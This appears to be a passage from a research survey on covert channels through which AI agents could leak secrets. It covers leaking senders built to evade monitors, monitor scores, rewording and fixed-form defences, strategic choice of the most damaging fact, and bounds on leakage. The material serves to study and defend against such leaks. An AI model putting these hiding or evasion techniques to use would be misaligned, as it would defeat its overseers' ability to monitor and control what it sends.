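But if the auditor knew the private fact behind each message, it could correctly tell the two assistants apart 75% of the time after a single message, compared with 50% by guessing. If it had the full private record paired with each message, and enough data to know their joint probabilities, it could calculate exactly how much the messages reveal.

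But such an auditor needs access to all the private data and a trustworthy record of what the assistant had read. Even then, it can miss what a receiver learns by combining the messages with a secret key shared with the sender.

An audit without this pairing can establish the total leak only if every possible task determines either the rest of the private record or the authorised message. In the first case, nothing is left to leak, and in the second, the assistant has no choice about what to write. Ordinary emails fit neither case.

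A sender who leaks repeatedly must make the whole series of messages look ordinary, as well as each message separately. For example, an honest assistant might make an independent fifty-fifty choice in each of two messages, while a leaking one makes the first choice the same way and then always repeats it. Each of the leaking assistant's messages looks normal alone, but its two choices always match, whereas an honest assistant's match only half the time.

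A longer series of messages can also leak more. Pandey and colleagues calculated a case in which an honest assistant sends one of two possible messages two thirds of the time and the other one third. A single message could reveal at most 0.459 bits. Two messages in a row could reveal up to 1.394 bits if the sender knew both private facts in advance, and up to 1.099 bits if it learned them one at a time. Doubling the single-message limit would give 0.918 bits, which underestimates the risk in both cases.

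### Monitors against two leaking senders

Pandey and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with 64 invented incident records. They built one sender that slightly changes the probabilities of the messages and another designed to preserve them. The first let a receiver recover the private fact in all 8,192 test rounds and still routed 98.60% of reports correctly, compared with 98.90% for the honest model. The second revealed the fact in 97.7% of rounds.

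Each monitor's score in the table is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen leaking sample as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Monitor | Sender that changes the probabilities | Sender designed to preserve them |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for unusual text, one message | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Knows the first sender's method, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
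| Knows the first sender's method, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the private fact, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second and third rows show how much it helps to observe an imperfect sender for longer. Even with a score of 0.972, the monitor caught only 56% of the leaking collections at the alarm threshold the researchers had set in advance, and it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the honest ones. It also had more information about the model's output than a real monitor would have.

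The first sender is hardest to detect when the honest assistant's messages reveal little about the private fact. Pandey and colleagues proved that, in a balanced case, the change a monitor can look for is proportional to how much honest messages already depend on that fact, so there is no change to detect if they don't depend on it at all.

The honest model in the test was instructed not to mention the administrative fields, but 18.8% of its messages openly stated at least one. These leaks happened without an attacker, and an ordinary check of the text could catch them.

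The percentages come from one small model and one artificial task, so they may not carry over to other agents. The limit on what an auditor can learn is a theorem and doesn't depend on the model. How much that limit matters in practice depends on whether an attacker can gain control of the software that produces the assistant's messages, as the first sender in the test must.

### One fixed message for each answer

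Pandey and colleagues got much better results by taking away the assistant's choice of words. The receiver in their test needs to know only which of 16 teams should handle a report. They put a small trusted program between the two agents. It reads the assistant's message, identifies the team and sends the receiver one fixed message for that team. If it can't find a valid team, it sends a fixed rejection. The program never sees the private record.

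This canonical format makes the program an active warden that doesn't have to detect whether the original message contained hidden data. Against the first leaking sender, the receiver's success rate in recovering the private fact fell from 100% to 49.95%, about chance. Every report still went to the same team, because the canonical message contains everything the receiver had used.

The format also allows a guarantee against other senders. With 17 possible messages, a sender could in theory convey up to 4.09 bits, most of them the legitimate choice of team. But when the assistant names the right team, the team alone determines the message, which then says nothing more about the private fact. Only mistakes can carry extra information. If a share ε of reports go to the wrong team or are rejected, and the private fact is equally likely to be yes or no for each team, then

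leak ≤ 2ε bits per message

In the test, ε was 1.40%, so the remaining leak was at most 0.028 bits. Any method of guessing the private fact would have been right between 48.6% and 51.4% of the time. Allowing for chance in the measured error rate raises the limit to 0.033 bits. The guarantee holds whatever the sender does, even if it shares a secret key with the receiver.

A sender can leak more only by misrouting more reports, and the owner can notice that, just as Lampson's customer could notice bad work.

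The same approach would suit many exchanges between programs, such as approving a request or choosing a delivery date. It does not extend to receivers that need free text, which Pandey and colleagues exclude. For example, an assistant that answers its user's email has to choose its own words.

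## Can hidden data be destroyed without being found?

An overseer can destroy a lot of hidden data without finding it by rewriting every outgoing message to keep its meaning but change everything else. In tests on text, images and sound, this has removed nearly all the data that researchers hid. But rewriting can't remove information that the meaning itself carries, and more thorough methods burden honest users more.

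The fixed messages that Pandey and colleagues tested work this way, but they are useful only when the receiver needs one of a few answers. Most of what an agent sends is less predictable.

### The warden who rewrites everything

An active warden changes every message, suspicious or not. *Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)* (2013) gives the example of censors in the Second World War, who opened soldiers' letters and reworded them to keep the news but remove any hidden message. According to legend, one recipient wrote back to ask, "Is father dead or deceased?" The question exposed the correspondents, because the choice between those words matters only if it carries a message.

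An active warden alters every message without needing to detect hidden data, so the mathematical limits on detection don't protect the sender. A sender can match the probabilities of ordinary messages perfectly and still lose the hidden data. The drawback is that this alters honest messages too.

Researchers built software wardens for computer networks in 2003 and later ran them on network switches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a warden for AI data centres to help inspectors enforce a future international agreement. An operator could otherwise run forbidden work and smuggle out the results. The warden would sit on every link to the outside world and resend each packet with new timing and new values in the header fields that a sender can normally choose.

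Some of those values have to be unpredictable, or an outsider could hijack the connection. For these, the device inserts random numbers instead of a standard one, and the operator and the inspector generate them together so that neither can choose them. The device doesn't change the content of the packets. Cankaya and colleagues leave rewriting prompts and media files to future research, because changing them might make the service worse.

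### Standard forms and fixed release times

The least disruptive way to rewrite content is to put it in one standard form. Programs often exchange data as a list of named fields whose order doesn't matter to the receiver. Three fields can come in six orders, so the order alone could carry log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of hidden data. Software that always sorts the fields destroys anything hidden in their order, and honest users lose nothing. Standardising how text is stored doesn't affect them either if the page looks the same afterwards.

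*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that applies such standard forms to an agent's messages from the day its owner installs it. The monitor can also standardise layout and word choice, but a table or code may depend on its exact spacing, and a writer may have had a reason to prefer one synonym to another.

An agent can also pass information through the timing of its messages. Random delays weaken this signal but don't stop it, as with the noisy clocks of older secure systems. A fixed release schedule works better. In Metere's test, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the channel open, while releasing messages at fixed intervals left nothing measurable.

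If the monitor released one message a minute, a reply would wait 30 seconds on average. That delay hardly matters for email but would ruin a live conversation.

### Coarser images and sound

Images and recordings contain detail that people don't notice, so a warden can remove some of it. Frants and Agaian (2025), in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, tested a gateway that treats every image without first checking it for hidden data. They generated 64 small images with hidden messages and checked whether the receiver's software could still recover each message after treatment. The table gives the visible change on a scale where 0 means the original and treated images are identical.

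| Treatment | Messages lost | Visible change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0 | under 1 ms |
| Light recompression | 89.1% | 0.003 | 2 ms |
| Stronger recompression | 100% | 0.013 | 2 ms |
| Resizing | 59.4% | 0.065 | 2 ms |
| Strong blur | 100% | 0.261 | 2 ms |
| New method, gentler version | 98.4% | 0.002 | 83 ms |
| New method, stronger version | 100% | 0.005 | 83 ms |

The new method uses an image-generating model to calculate a tiny change that should disrupt the receiver as much as possible. It damages the image less than strong recompression does but takes about 40 times as long. Recompression is good enough for many purposes and takes little compute. Resizing changed the image more than recompression did but destroyed fewer messages, so visible damage is not a reliable measure of how well a method destroys hidden data.

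Frants and Agaian tested their method on only one hiding system. The method exploits a weakness that many systems of that kind share, and it may work less well against other kinds.

Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023), in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, tested how much noise to use when removing hidden data from images. They hid one picture inside another, added noise and had an image model remove it. A noise level passed only if the visible picture still closely matched the original and the hidden one could no longer be recovered. Too little noise left the hidden picture recognisable, and too much blurred the visible one. Fewer than half of the noise levels they tried passed.

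Of four methods, only theirs, at a suitable strength, passed for all three ways of hiding a picture. But it took about two seconds to clean an image only 128 pixels wide. The cleaned images scored between 0.75 and 0.84 for structural similarity, where 1 means no change. That much change may be acceptable in a holiday photograph, but probably not in a medical scan.

Robinette and colleagues also cleaned 250 short recordings that contained hidden text. Afterwards, the receiver got between 44% and 49% of the hidden bits wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a message as destroyed once more than 20% of its bits were wrong, which is a much more lenient standard. By Shannon's formula, a channel with 20% random errors can still carry 0.28 bits per bit sent, and one with 44% can still carry about 0.01. They judged sound quality by comparing waveforms, which may not match what a listener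 would notice.

### Rewording by another model

A message can also be hidden in the choice of words. Putting text in a standard form removes those choices only where the designer has listed the alternatives. A language model can instead reword the whole text. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested this with several programs that hid data in a model's answers. They used a weaker model, GPT-3.5, for the rewording because a strong one might detect the hidden data and reproduce it in the new text.

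Rewording nearly always reduced the hidden data to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 85 kilobytes, or roughly 14,000 words, but leaking one yes/no answer would take only a few sentences.

Rewording only slightly reduced the quality of worked answers to maths problems, but an automated judge scored reworded answers to open-ended questions 8% lower. Roger and Greenblatt expected larger losses where the exact wording matters, as in poetry. Rewording GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 added 50% to the time and, at October 2023 prices, 5% to the cost.

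Some choices are too hard for a weaker model to replace. If a text illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, the weaker model may not find another that works. If a program performs two steps in a certain order, the weaker model may not know whether it can safely swap them. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the first model for output that is needlessly hard to reword, such as an obscure example where a standard one would do.

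These results come from old models. They do not show how much hidden data a weak model could remove from text written by the strongest models of 2026, which may hide it in subtler ways.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) adds that rewording can help either by making the text less useful to the intended receiver or by making it easier for a monitor to understand. The second effect doesn't destroy the hidden data, but it gives the monitor a better chance of noticing it. In the paper's test, a model trained to reword text narrowed the gap between what the receiver and the monitor could use.

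Rewording also brings back the risk of prompt injection, because the rewording model has to read text that an attacker may have influenced. Metere's monitor gives this model a fixed prompt to treat the text only as data. Metere acknowledges that a good enough injection could still get past this.

### A fixed menu in place of free text

The most drastic measure is to have the agent fill in a form with fixed choices instead of writing freely. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, compared several kinds of restriction on messages between agents built on small open models, using tasks that included planning, negotiation and summarising. Tailor then used a program to try to infer the sender's hidden information from the messages.

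| Messages allowed | Usefulness (0 to 1) | Tasks done exactly right | Hidden information guessed, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.705 | 62.5% | 31.5 points |
| Free text, audited but not blocked | 0.705 | 62.5% | 31.5 points |
| Reworded text | 0.704 | 59.7% | 24.1 points |
| Sanitised text | 0.800 | 74.8% | 18.1 points |
| Fixed form | 0.900 | 83.3% | 0 points |

The fixed form stopped the leak and also raised the agents' usefulness score. The gain is plausible for tasks with structured answers, because a form prevents mistakes and the score also rewards correct formatting. The comparison doesn't cover work that can't fit a fixed form, such as writing a letter of condolence.

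Rewording helped much less here than in Roger and Greenblatt's test. A likely reason is that these agents could also pass information through their choice of proposed action, which a faithful rewording doesn't change.

Tailor's full system also requires each message to come with a cryptographic proof that it follows the rules. Checking a proof is quick, but producing one takes about 27.5 seconds. Requiring a proof for only about one message in six cuts the typical delay for the others to under a millisecond.

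### One monitor, fifteen senders

Metere's monitor combines most of these measures. It is a reference monitor, which is a small, tamper-resistant checkpoint that every message must pass through. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send and when, but not the monitor or the computer it runs on.

Text goes through ten stages. Some check for secrets or estimate how much hidden data a message could carry, others rewrite the message, and the last stages control timing and volume. For each destination, the monitor keeps a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks suspicious messages to that destination. The estimates are deliberately high, so an ordinary attachment can also use up the budget.

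Metere tested the monitor with fifteen programs that hide data in text, images, sound or timing, each with a matching receiver. He wrote all fifteen himself, and his company, Enclawed, develops the software that includes the monitor. In each trial, one program hid a random string of bits and its receiver tried to read whatever got through. He measured how much hidden data survived by calculating the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones.

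When every text stage enforced its rules, the measured residual capacity fell to zero in all the tested text channels. In the default mode, most stages only record what they would have done, so that a new installation doesn't spoil legitimate messages. This mode reduced capacity by an average of 60%, closing some text channels completely and leaving others fully open. The monitor flagged every attempt in the text channels, but a flag doesn't stop an attempt unless someone acts on it.

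Metere also measured the zero without one of the strongest stages, rewording by a language model, because that stage's results vary from run to run.

Making an image's colours slightly coarser reduced the tested receivers to guessing, and the change was too small to see. Data hidden in average brightness was harder to destroy, because a receiver can read it even from a poor copy and giving every image the same brightness would ruin the images. The monitor therefore rounds each image's average brightness to one of eight levels by default, which limits this channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. A sender could still leak a 256-bit key in 86 images, unless the budget stopped it first. Using only two levels would lower the limit to one bit per image but distort the images more.

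### Signatures from trusted producers

Treating every image and recording would also damage legitimate ones. Exempting genuine media would require a program that reliably recognises them, and Metere argues that no program can do so. Someone can turn data into sounds that resemble music or patterns that resemble a picture, and adjust them to match whatever features the program checks for. A strict program would also reject a lot of real music.

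The monitor instead checks where a file came from. When the system starts, its owner lists the programs trusted to produce media and the kinds of file each deployment may send, such as synthesised speech, charts or screenshots. A trusted program attaches a digital signature to each file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. The monitor passes a file unaltered if the signature is valid, belongs to that exact file and covers a permitted kind. It scrambles everything else, and if the owner hasn't listed any trusted programs, it scrambles all media.

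This means trusting certain programs instead of judging content. An attacker who takes over a trusted program can use it to sign anything until it restarts. Metere limits the danger by issuing a new key for each run and recording who started the program.

Even a program that works correctly can sign a file that leaks data. For example, a chart program accurately charts whatever numbers the agent supplies. Its signature shows which program drew the chart, but not why the agent chose those numbers. Since the signed chart is also not scrambled, something else has to check the agent's choices.

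### Why zero in a test is not zero in general

Metere's test covers only fifteen sender programs, so it gives a lower limit on how much data the monitor could let through. A different program might get more data through, especially if its author had studied the monitor. Metere invites others to add programs to the test, which would make a low score more convincing but could not establish an upper limit.

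The measurement also has limited precision. The main text test ran 20 trials per channel and treated any estimate below zero as zero, so it can't distinguish a closed channel from one that leaks very slowly. In Tailor's strictest tests, the program guessing the hidden information did no better than chance, but a separate estimate of mutual information was still 0.064 bits. That could be a small leak or an error, since such estimates tend to be too high on small samples.

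A finding that zero hidden bits get through is more trustworthy when the rewriting removes a choice entirely. If the software always puts three fields in the same order, whichever of the six possible orders the sender chose, the order carries exactly zero bits to the receiver. No test of senders is needed to establish this, but somebody must first have thought of field order as a way to hide data, which is the weakness Lampson conceded for every defence of this kind.

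Measures that only disturb a message can't give the same assurance. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* analyses a warden who may distort messages but must keep them close to the original. Under its simplified model of ordinary messages, senders can still pass hidden data at a positive rate without anyone being able to detect it.

Suppose the agent sends bits that look random and the warden flips 5% of them at random. By Shannon's formula, the agent can still get up to 0.71 bits of hidden data through per bit sent. To stop the leak completely, the warden would have to flip half the bits at random, which would also destroy the original message.

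### The limit set by meaning

Suppose a user asks an agent to propose a time for a meeting, and eight times would suit everyone equally well. The agent can pass on 3 bits by choosing one of them. A warden can reword the email, standardise its layout and delay it, but has to leave the proposed time alone. In general, if a task leaves M equally acceptable answers, the choice between them can carry

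log₂ M bits

Tailor proved that at least this much can leak when senders can choose any acceptable answer and the receiver can tell the answers apart.

The bound applies to each message, so the total leak can grow with every message. An agent that chose among eight equally good answers each time could leak a 256-bit key in 86 messages. Tailor's results fit a bound that depends on the number of acceptable answers. The guessing program did about 35 percentage points better than chance on planning and negotiation, which leave many, but only 2 points better on summarising.

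The limit also applies to images. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) describes a toy problem in which a box appears in one of four places in a picture, and the box's position encodes the message. Having an image model regenerate the picture removes data hidden in fine detail, but the box stays where it was. The paper's solution was to edit the picture to move the box, which destroyed the intended message in every test image but also changed what the picture showed.

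If the editor always moves the box, a little information remains. A receiver who knows that the box has moved can rule out its current place as the original one, which gives them about 0.4 bits. To remove all the information, the editor would have to choose among all four places at random, sometimes leaving the box where it was.

The same remedy works for the meeting. A trusted program could choose the earliest suitable time, or pick one at random, so that the agent no longer chooses. But the program has to know which times are equally good. If the agent supplies that list, it can pass on information by leaving times out, and if the program works out the list itself, it is doing part of the agent's job. And if the user wanted the agent to judge which time was best, the program's choice would ignore that judgement.

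Sending or not sending a message is also a signal. Metere accepts that one bit can always leak this way. If the monitor releases messages on a fixed schedule, each slot can leak a bit by being filled or empty. The monitor can fill empty slots with meaningless messages, but Metere leaves this off by default because it is intrusive. Programs can exchange filler all day without bothering anyone, but few people would tolerate a meaningless email every hour.

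## How much leakage can an overseer accept?

An overseer can accept a leak of many thousands of bits per second when the secret is a terabyte file, but less than one bit in total when the secret is a yes/no fact. A cap on leaked bits limits how much the leak can improve an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. This protects an encryption key well because the attacker starts with almost no chance of guessing it, but it does little for a medical diagnosis that the attacker already had a 50% chance of guessing.

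Some leakage usually remains, so an overseer has to decide how much to accept. For example, an agent can send log₂ M bits by choosing among M equally good answers.

### Using the last bit for the worst fact

For channels that nobody can close, Lampson advised reducing the capacity as far as possible. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may not reduce the harm if the sender and receiver are strategic, meaning they can reason about what is worth sending. He calls this the strategic confinement problem.

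Suppose a bank customer's file contains a million bits and the service can pass only one bit to its owner. A simple dishonest program might send the first bit of the file, which is probably worthless. A strategic program would work out whether the customer is likely to default on a loan and send the answer.

The owner has to know which question the bit answers. Schroeder de Witt explains that two agents with similar knowledge of the world may pick the same question without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices, which people converge on because they stand out. Two friends who have to meet in a strange city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main railway station. If creditworthiness is the obvious damaging fact in a bank file, both agents can settle on it, and the channel only has to carry a yes or no.

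Schroeder de Witt describes the evidence that independent agents can agree on a covert scheme as preliminary. He cites several studies in which language models converged on the same choices in coordination games, and says that agreement on a covert scheme seems to depend on shared materials and repeated contact.

Prompt injection makes the attacker's job easier because the planted instruction can name the fact to send, so the agent and the attacker don't need to choose the same fact independently. The attacker only has to know roughly what kind of secret the agent holds, which is often easy to guess from the owner's profession.

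Schroeder de Witt partly agrees with the objection that this is just compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook, and notes that the classical theory already allowed the sender to use any code. He is concerned with how the sender decides what to keep. A strategic sender preserves whatever does the most damage, rather than trying to preserve as much of the file as possible, as ordinary compression does.

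### When few bits do mean little harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions under which a small leak does imply small harm. An overseer needs to establish only one of them:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough background to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact they could choose.

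It would be hard to show that a modern agent is not strategic, since people buy agents for their ability to plan and reason. Even an agent that plans poorly may count as strategic if an attacker has done the planning and put it into an instruction. It is at least as hard to show that the two sides lack shared background when both run on the same model.

The condition on capacity is more practical because an overseer can sometimes calculate it. Ordinary limits satisfy it when the harm depends on a large part of the data, as with a stolen database, but rarely when the secret is a yes/no fact, whose entropy is at most one bit. The diagnosis of a disease that affects one person in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, and the channel would have to carry less than that in total over all the messages the agent ever sends.

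Even that may not be enough. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and an agent can send one yes/no signal that arrives wrong 10% of the time. The channel's capacity is 0.53 bits, well below the one bit of entropy in the diagnosis, but the receiver still ends up 90% sure of the answer. An overseer should use the stricter standard that Schroeder de Witt sets elsewhere in his note, which is that the channel should carry almost no information about the damaging fact.

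### Measuring what an attacker gains

Researchers in quantitative information flow, who study how to measure leaks from programs, had already found that the number of bits leaked can be a poor guide to the danger. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) considered an attacker who gets one guess at a secret. He argued that a measure of leakage should help us calculate how likely that guess is to succeed, and that the usual measures, based on Shannon entropy and mutual information, do not.

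Two programs with the same mutual information can pose very different risks. For example, one might always reveal the first 32 bits of a 256-bit key, while the other reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. Mutual information is 32 bits for both, but an attacker's chance of guessing the key is 1 in 2²²⁴ after running the first and just over 1 in 8 after running the second.

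*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains why mutual information, the usual measure of leakage, misleads here. It is a kind of average over many uses of a channel. That suits an engineer who wants to send a long message, but an attacker may see only one output.

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim et al., 2012) proposes measuring a leak by how much it helps a particular attacker. The analyst chooses a gain function g(w, x), the value to the attacker of taking action w when the secret is x. The function can reward guessing the whole secret, guessing close to it, guessing one part of it, or succeeding within a certain number of tries.

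Let π(x) be the probability of secret x before the leak. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected gain, which is

V(before) = max over w of Σ π(x) g(w, x)

Once the attacker has seen an output y, the probabilities change and a different action may be best. Averaging over the possible outputs gives

V(after) = Σ p(y) × [max over w of Σ p(x|y) g(w, x)]

The leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

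leakage = log₂ [V(after) / V(before)]

Measured leakage can depend heavily on the gain function. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an imperfect cancer test. One person in 125 has the cancer, and the test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 7% of people who don't. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible will guess "no cancer" whatever the result, because most positive results are false alarms. By that measure the test leaks nothing. But if finding a real case is worth 124 times as much as correctly ruling one out, the test multiplies the expected gain by 1.83.

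### The most that k bits can do

An overseer usually doesn't know what an attacker values. Alvim and colleagues proved a result that avoids the problem, which later papers call the Miracle Theorem. If a channel's capacity is k bits and no gain is negative, then

V(after) ≤ 2ᵏ × V(before)

for every gain function and every set of starting probabilities. One bit can at most double the attacker's expected gain, and ten bits can multiply it by at most 1,024.

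When the message can take 2ᵏ values, the reason is that an attacker who has received nothing can pick one at random and act as if it had arrived. The guess is right with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the attacker then does as well as someone who had read the message. A wrong guess loses nothing, because gains are never negative. The attacker's expected gain from guessing is therefore at least 1/2ᵏ of the expected gain from reading the message.

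Capacity has a special meaning in this theorem. It is the min-capacity,

k = log₂ Σ [max over x of p(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. For a channel without noise, it equals log₂ of the number of messages, the same as Shannon's capacity. For a noisy channel it can be higher. The signal with 10% errors has a min-capacity of log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, compared with a Shannon capacity of 0.53. The higher figure is the one that predicts the danger, since the receiver's chance of guessing the diagnosis rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8.

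This measure also avoids Smith's problem, because the program that reveals the key one time in eight has a min-capacity of about 253 bits. An overseer who adds noise to a channel and reports the new Shannon capacity may therefore underestimate the risk to a short secret.

The theorem covers every code that the sender could invent, including one that picks out the most damaging fact. It also covers facts that nobody has yet connected to the data. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish, which may be harmless to reveal today but could become sensitive if medical researchers link it to a disease. They proved that a channel can't leak more about such a related secret than its capacity allows. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) notes that there is always some combination of probabilities and gains that reaches the general limit, so nobody can lower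 that limit without knowing more about the attacker.

The requirement that no gain be negative excludes some realistic attackers, such as a blackmailer who makes £10,000 by threatening a person who has a secret and loses £10,000 by threatening a person who doesn't. At even odds, the blackmailer expects to make nothing. One bit revealing whether the person has a secret raises the expected gain to £5,000, an increase that can't be expressed as a multiple of the original gain because that gain was zero.

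*An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) shows that leakage can also exceed the usual capacity if the attacker, because of their attitude to risk, does not value prospects by their ordinary average. For example, a cautious attacker might value an even chance of a prize at only a quarter of the prize. A single bit that makes the prize certain would then quadruple the value of the attacker's prospect, even though the theorem for ordinary averages allows only a doubling.

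### A key and a diagnosis

The theorem treats these two leaks in exactly the same way:

| Secret | Chance of a correct guess before | After one leaked bit |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 1 in 2²⁵⁶ | 1 in 2²⁵⁵ |
| Diagnosis at even odds | 50% | 100% |

Both chances double. The owner of the key has lost nothing of importance, while the patient has lost the whole secret.

Alvim and colleagues describe the same effect with 1,000 users who each have a 10-bit password. A faulty program reveals the password of one user chosen at random. An attacker's chance of guessing the entire list rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. If the attacker needs only one password and can choose whose to guess, the chance of success rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024.

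They therefore recommend looking at the difference V(after) − V(before) as well as the ratio. The difference is tiny for the key and 50 percentage points for the diagnosis. If gains are measured in money, the difference is the expected profit from the leak, which an attacker can compare with the cost of obtaining the leak. The difference also works for the blackmailer, because it doesn't require gains to be positive.

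The ratio is still useful for setting a limit. If V is what the attacker could expect to gain without any leak, and T is the most that the owner will tolerate, the theorem guarantees safety as long as

k ≤ log₂ (T / V)

Suppose an attacker can test 2⁸⁰ keys, and the owner of a 256-bit key will accept a 1 in 2³⁰ (about one in a billion) chance that the attacker finds it. Without a leak, the attacker succeeds with probability 2⁸⁰ / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹⁷⁶. The owner can therefore tolerate a leak of 176 − 30 = 146 bits over the life of the key.

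Suppose the patient will accept an attacker's confidence in the diagnosis rising from 50% to 55%. Total leakage must then never exceed log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits. An agent that can choose freely between two wordings of a single email can leak one bit, which exceeds this limit.

### What remains in dispute

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that this earlier research already measured leaks by their value to an attacker, and that it covered attackers who adapt, secrets that change over time, and games between attackers and defenders. In his view, though, these models fix the attacker's gains in advance, whereas strategic agents choose which fact to leak.

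That difference matters less than he suggests. The theorem holds for every non-negative gain function, so the overseer does not have to predict which fact the sender will choose. The theorem's reasoning also extends to two agents that use a signal to coordinate an attack. Without the signal, the receiving agent could still guess it correctly one time in 2ᵏ.

But his main conclusion holds. The theorem limits the harm only to a multiple of what an attacker could have achieved anyway. When the attacker starts with a reasonable chance, one bit can be enough for the worst outcome. When the attacker would otherwise have been too unsure to act, as in the blackmailer's case, even that limit no longer holds. Schroeder de Witt argues that designers often take the classical guarantees to cover more than they do, not that the guarantees are false.

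He is less convincing when he writes that reducing capacity can never bring it to zero while the system remains useful. The fixed messages that Pandey and colleagues tested reduced it to zero and kept the system useful for every report sent to the correct team. His claim is more plausible for agents that write free text.

He also argues that more capable AI will help those who leak more than those who watch. Greater capability mainly helps monitors detect hidden messages and reduce the capacity for sending them, while it helps agents hide messages and choose what to send. If agents can authenticate their messages to each other, an overseer can no longer test them by posing as a partner. His argument is about which skills matter and includes no measurements of how fast either side is improving. He concedes that no known hiding scheme is guaranteed to survive a monitor who deliberately alters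 messages, so overseers still have that option.

He recommends giving agents incentives not to cause harm and controlling what they know in common, though he admits it's unclear what tools could control that shared knowledge. Until such tools exist, an overseer can at least set different limits for different secrets.

### A budget for each asset

If an agent sends 1,000 messages a day and each has eight equally acceptable versions, its choice of version can carry 3 bits per message. The agent can then leak 3,000 bits a day, or about 0.035 bits per second. That rate is below every threshold in the 1985 criteria, the lowest of which was 0.1 bits per second, but it is enough to leak eleven 256-bit keys a day.

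The table compares this agent with a channel running at 100 bits per second, the highest of those thresholds.

| Secret | Size | Time at 100 bits per second | Time at 3,000 bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | about 2,500 years | about 7 million years |
| One page of notes | 24,000 bits | 4 minutes | 8 days |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | under 3 seconds | 2 hours |
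| Yes/no fact | 1 bit | a hundredth of a second | the first message |

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Because the weights are so large, they are unusually easy to protect by limiting how fast data can leave the system. Even a limit as high as 250,000 bits per second would make the theft take a full year. Stealing a copy compressed to half the size would take half as long, which hardly matters if the limit leaves enough margin.

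The ideas behind a model are harder to protect than its weights. RAND, an American research institute, points out that companies can keep weights on a few secured servers, but algorithmic insights also exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. These insights can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as a conversation or a visible screen. If a page of notes can explain a valuable training method, the agent in the table could leak it in just over a week.

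A limit per second is wrong for the smaller secrets, as Moskowitz and Kang's objection about short messages implies. The owner of a key needs to limit the total leak before the key expires. If that limit is 146 bits, the agent could send 48 messages, which would take about 70 minutes if it spread them evenly. Replacing the key every hour would then keep the leak within the limit, but an agent that can send all 1,000 messages at once could leak the key within minutes. The software would therefore also have to limit the number of messages per hour.

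The limit also has to apply to the secret, not to each agent separately. If ten agents can read the same key and all write to the same outsider, together they can leak 30,000 bits a day. Metere's monitor has a different weakness. Its budgets refill, so a patient sender can leak a secret of any size, as long as the secret stays valuable long enough.

### Limits on outgoing data

The clearest current example of a bit limit protects model weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes security measures, including more than 100 controls, that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One control limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusually heavy traffic.

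Anthropic called these controls preliminary and gave no figure for the limit. It expected to lower the limit over time until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. The limit matters because detection takes time. At a gigabit per second, a terabyte could leave overnight in a little over two hours, but at 10 megabits per second it would take about nine days.

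Setting up the controls also helped Anthropic by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures as protecting model weights against non-state attackers, so the company did not present them as sufficient against a government's intelligence service.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced a scale of five security levels that also covers such attackers. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a company at level 1 can resist amateurs at best, one at level 3 can resist organised criminals or insiders, and one at level 5 can resist a state that has made it a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3.

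Guidance for level 5 calls for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. Such a limit works even if nobody detects that the weights are being stolen, whereas Anthropic's 2025 controls relied partly on spotting unusual traffic. But the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave.

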